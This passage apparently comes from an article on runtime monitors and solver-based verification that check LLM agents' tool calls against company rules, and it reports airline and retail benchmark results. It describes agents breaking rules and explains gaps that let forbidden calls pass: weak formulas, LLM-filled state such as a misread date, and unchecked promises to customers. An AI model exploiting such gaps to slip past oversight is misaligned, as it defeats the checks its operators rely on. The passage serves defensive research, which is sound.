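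The monitor contributed more to compliance than the proofs about plans. On the airline tasks, the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini had 13 violations with unverified plans and 10 with verified ones. It had 12 when it built plans from reusable, already verified parts, and adding the monitor reduced these to zero. The plans mainly helped the agent finish its tasks. With the reusable parts, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

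Writing the formulas took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks. He and colleagues corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rule set partly reflects what they learned from these tasks. A new rule set might contain undiscovered mistakes.

Checking single calls does not require a solver. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) translates written rules into ordinary code that accepts or rejects a call within microseconds. On τ²-bench, the share of database-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent. The airline agent also made far fewer database-changing calls, 116 instead of 353. The paper counts violations against a reference version of the rules instead of the version the code enforced. This may be why some violations remained, and it makes the result more informative than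 a perfect score against a system's own formulas.

### From written rules to formulas

Companies write their rules in ordinary language, and researchers often use language models to translate them into formulas. Winston and colleagues tried four ways to translate the airline's rules. Asking a model for the formulas directly produced syntax errors and undefined symbols. Sending Z3's error messages back to the model fixed the syntax, but the result left out many rules. An Amazon tool built for this purpose covered about 95% of the rules, as judged by a language model, but many of its formulas were too weak. Finally, they used the Amazon tool with special instructions and corrected its output manually, and they used this version in their experiment.

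One of the weak formulas said that if a customer booked within the last 24 hours, the agent may cancel:

recent → allowed

For a booking made three days ago, "recent" is false, so the formula is true whether "allowed" is true or false. Z3 can therefore set "allowed" to true and accept the cancellation. The rule was also meant to forbid cancellations outside the 24 hours, which requires the reverse implication, allowed → recent.

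A translation can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues describe a model that turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users, so the agent could never use any of them. Their program found structural defects of this kind in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. It repaired or rejected the defective rules by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments.

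Other problems come from the documents. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe the Amazon tool and apply it to an airline's refund rules. The rules first deny refunds to passengers who did not travel if the flight operated, then list exceptions, such as passengers who were denied boarding. The automatic translation made both statements absolute, so they contradicted each other. The rules also mention a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but don't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. A solver can't answer that, so someone at the airline has to decide.

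Amazon's tool checks a chatbot's answers against such formulas. Three language models translate each answer into logic, and the tool approves it only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the rules. In a test with 1,689 decisions, the tool approved 179 answers, ten of them wrongly, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. An and colleagues report 99.4% soundness because they divide the ten errors by all 1,689 decisions. The tool approved only 14.9% of the correct answers. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

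Nobody had reviewed the formulas in that test. For the airline's refund rules, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none on 62 test questions. Only about a third of these questions had been kept out of the review, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller.

Another way to find errors is to translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again. If the two formulas are φ and ψ, Z3 checks whether ¬(φ ↔ ψ) has a solution. If it has none (unsat), the formulas are equivalent. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. When the formulas disagreed, a language model looked for the faulty step and tried to repair it. A separate language model compared the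 English versions and judged that rules that still failed the check had changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed. But passing does not prove that a translation is right. If the first step changes "30 days after delivery" to "30 days after purchase", the later steps can preserve the mistake.

Training can make language models much better at using Z3. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected attempts in which a model wrote formulas, ran Z3 and reached the right answer. They trained other models to imitate the good ones, and then to prefer them over attempts that failed or made little real use of the solver. On 7,254 problems, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%. A 27-billion-parameter model was already 99.1% accurate, and training raised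 this to 99.5%.

Most of these problems are logic puzzles, arithmetic and exam questions with known answers. A company's rules usually don't come with answers to check against. A model can also reach the right answer with a formula that misstates part of the problem. In a more direct test, Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the formulas for the retail tasks. An agent had the same compliance and success rates with these formulas as with the handwritten ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one set of rules and one agent.

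### What the guarantee covers

If a monitor checks every call correctly, each call the program runs satisfies the formula, given the state recorded at the time of the check. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Lean instead of an SMT solver, similarly limits its guarantee to the formal rules and trusted inputs. *interwhen* (2026) also uses Lean, to prove that a check's code matches a formal version of the rule. A language model writes that formal version too, so the proof does not show that the formal version matches the rule's original text.

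The main argument for such checks is that their guarantee, like that of a robot's shield, holds whatever the policy outputs. A company can replace its language model without changing the formulas or repeating any proof. This advantage depends on where the recorded state comes from. If a language model fills in the values, as in the experiment by Winston and colleagues, a misread date can make a forbidden call pass. Agent-C avoids this problem by reading the values from the database.

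The main argument against relying on solvers is that the formulas leave out so much. They cover only the tool effects that someone has described and the rules that someone has translated. A check on tool calls does not cover what the agent tells the customer, so an agent can promise a refund that the monitor will later block. An agent that never refunds anything passes every check, which is why these studies report task success as well as violations.

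Some of these gaps are easier to close than those in a model of a robot. A refund tool is a program, so engineers can read its code, find the second payment and add it to the formula. They can't do the same for the delivery date, which depends on what the courier typed in.
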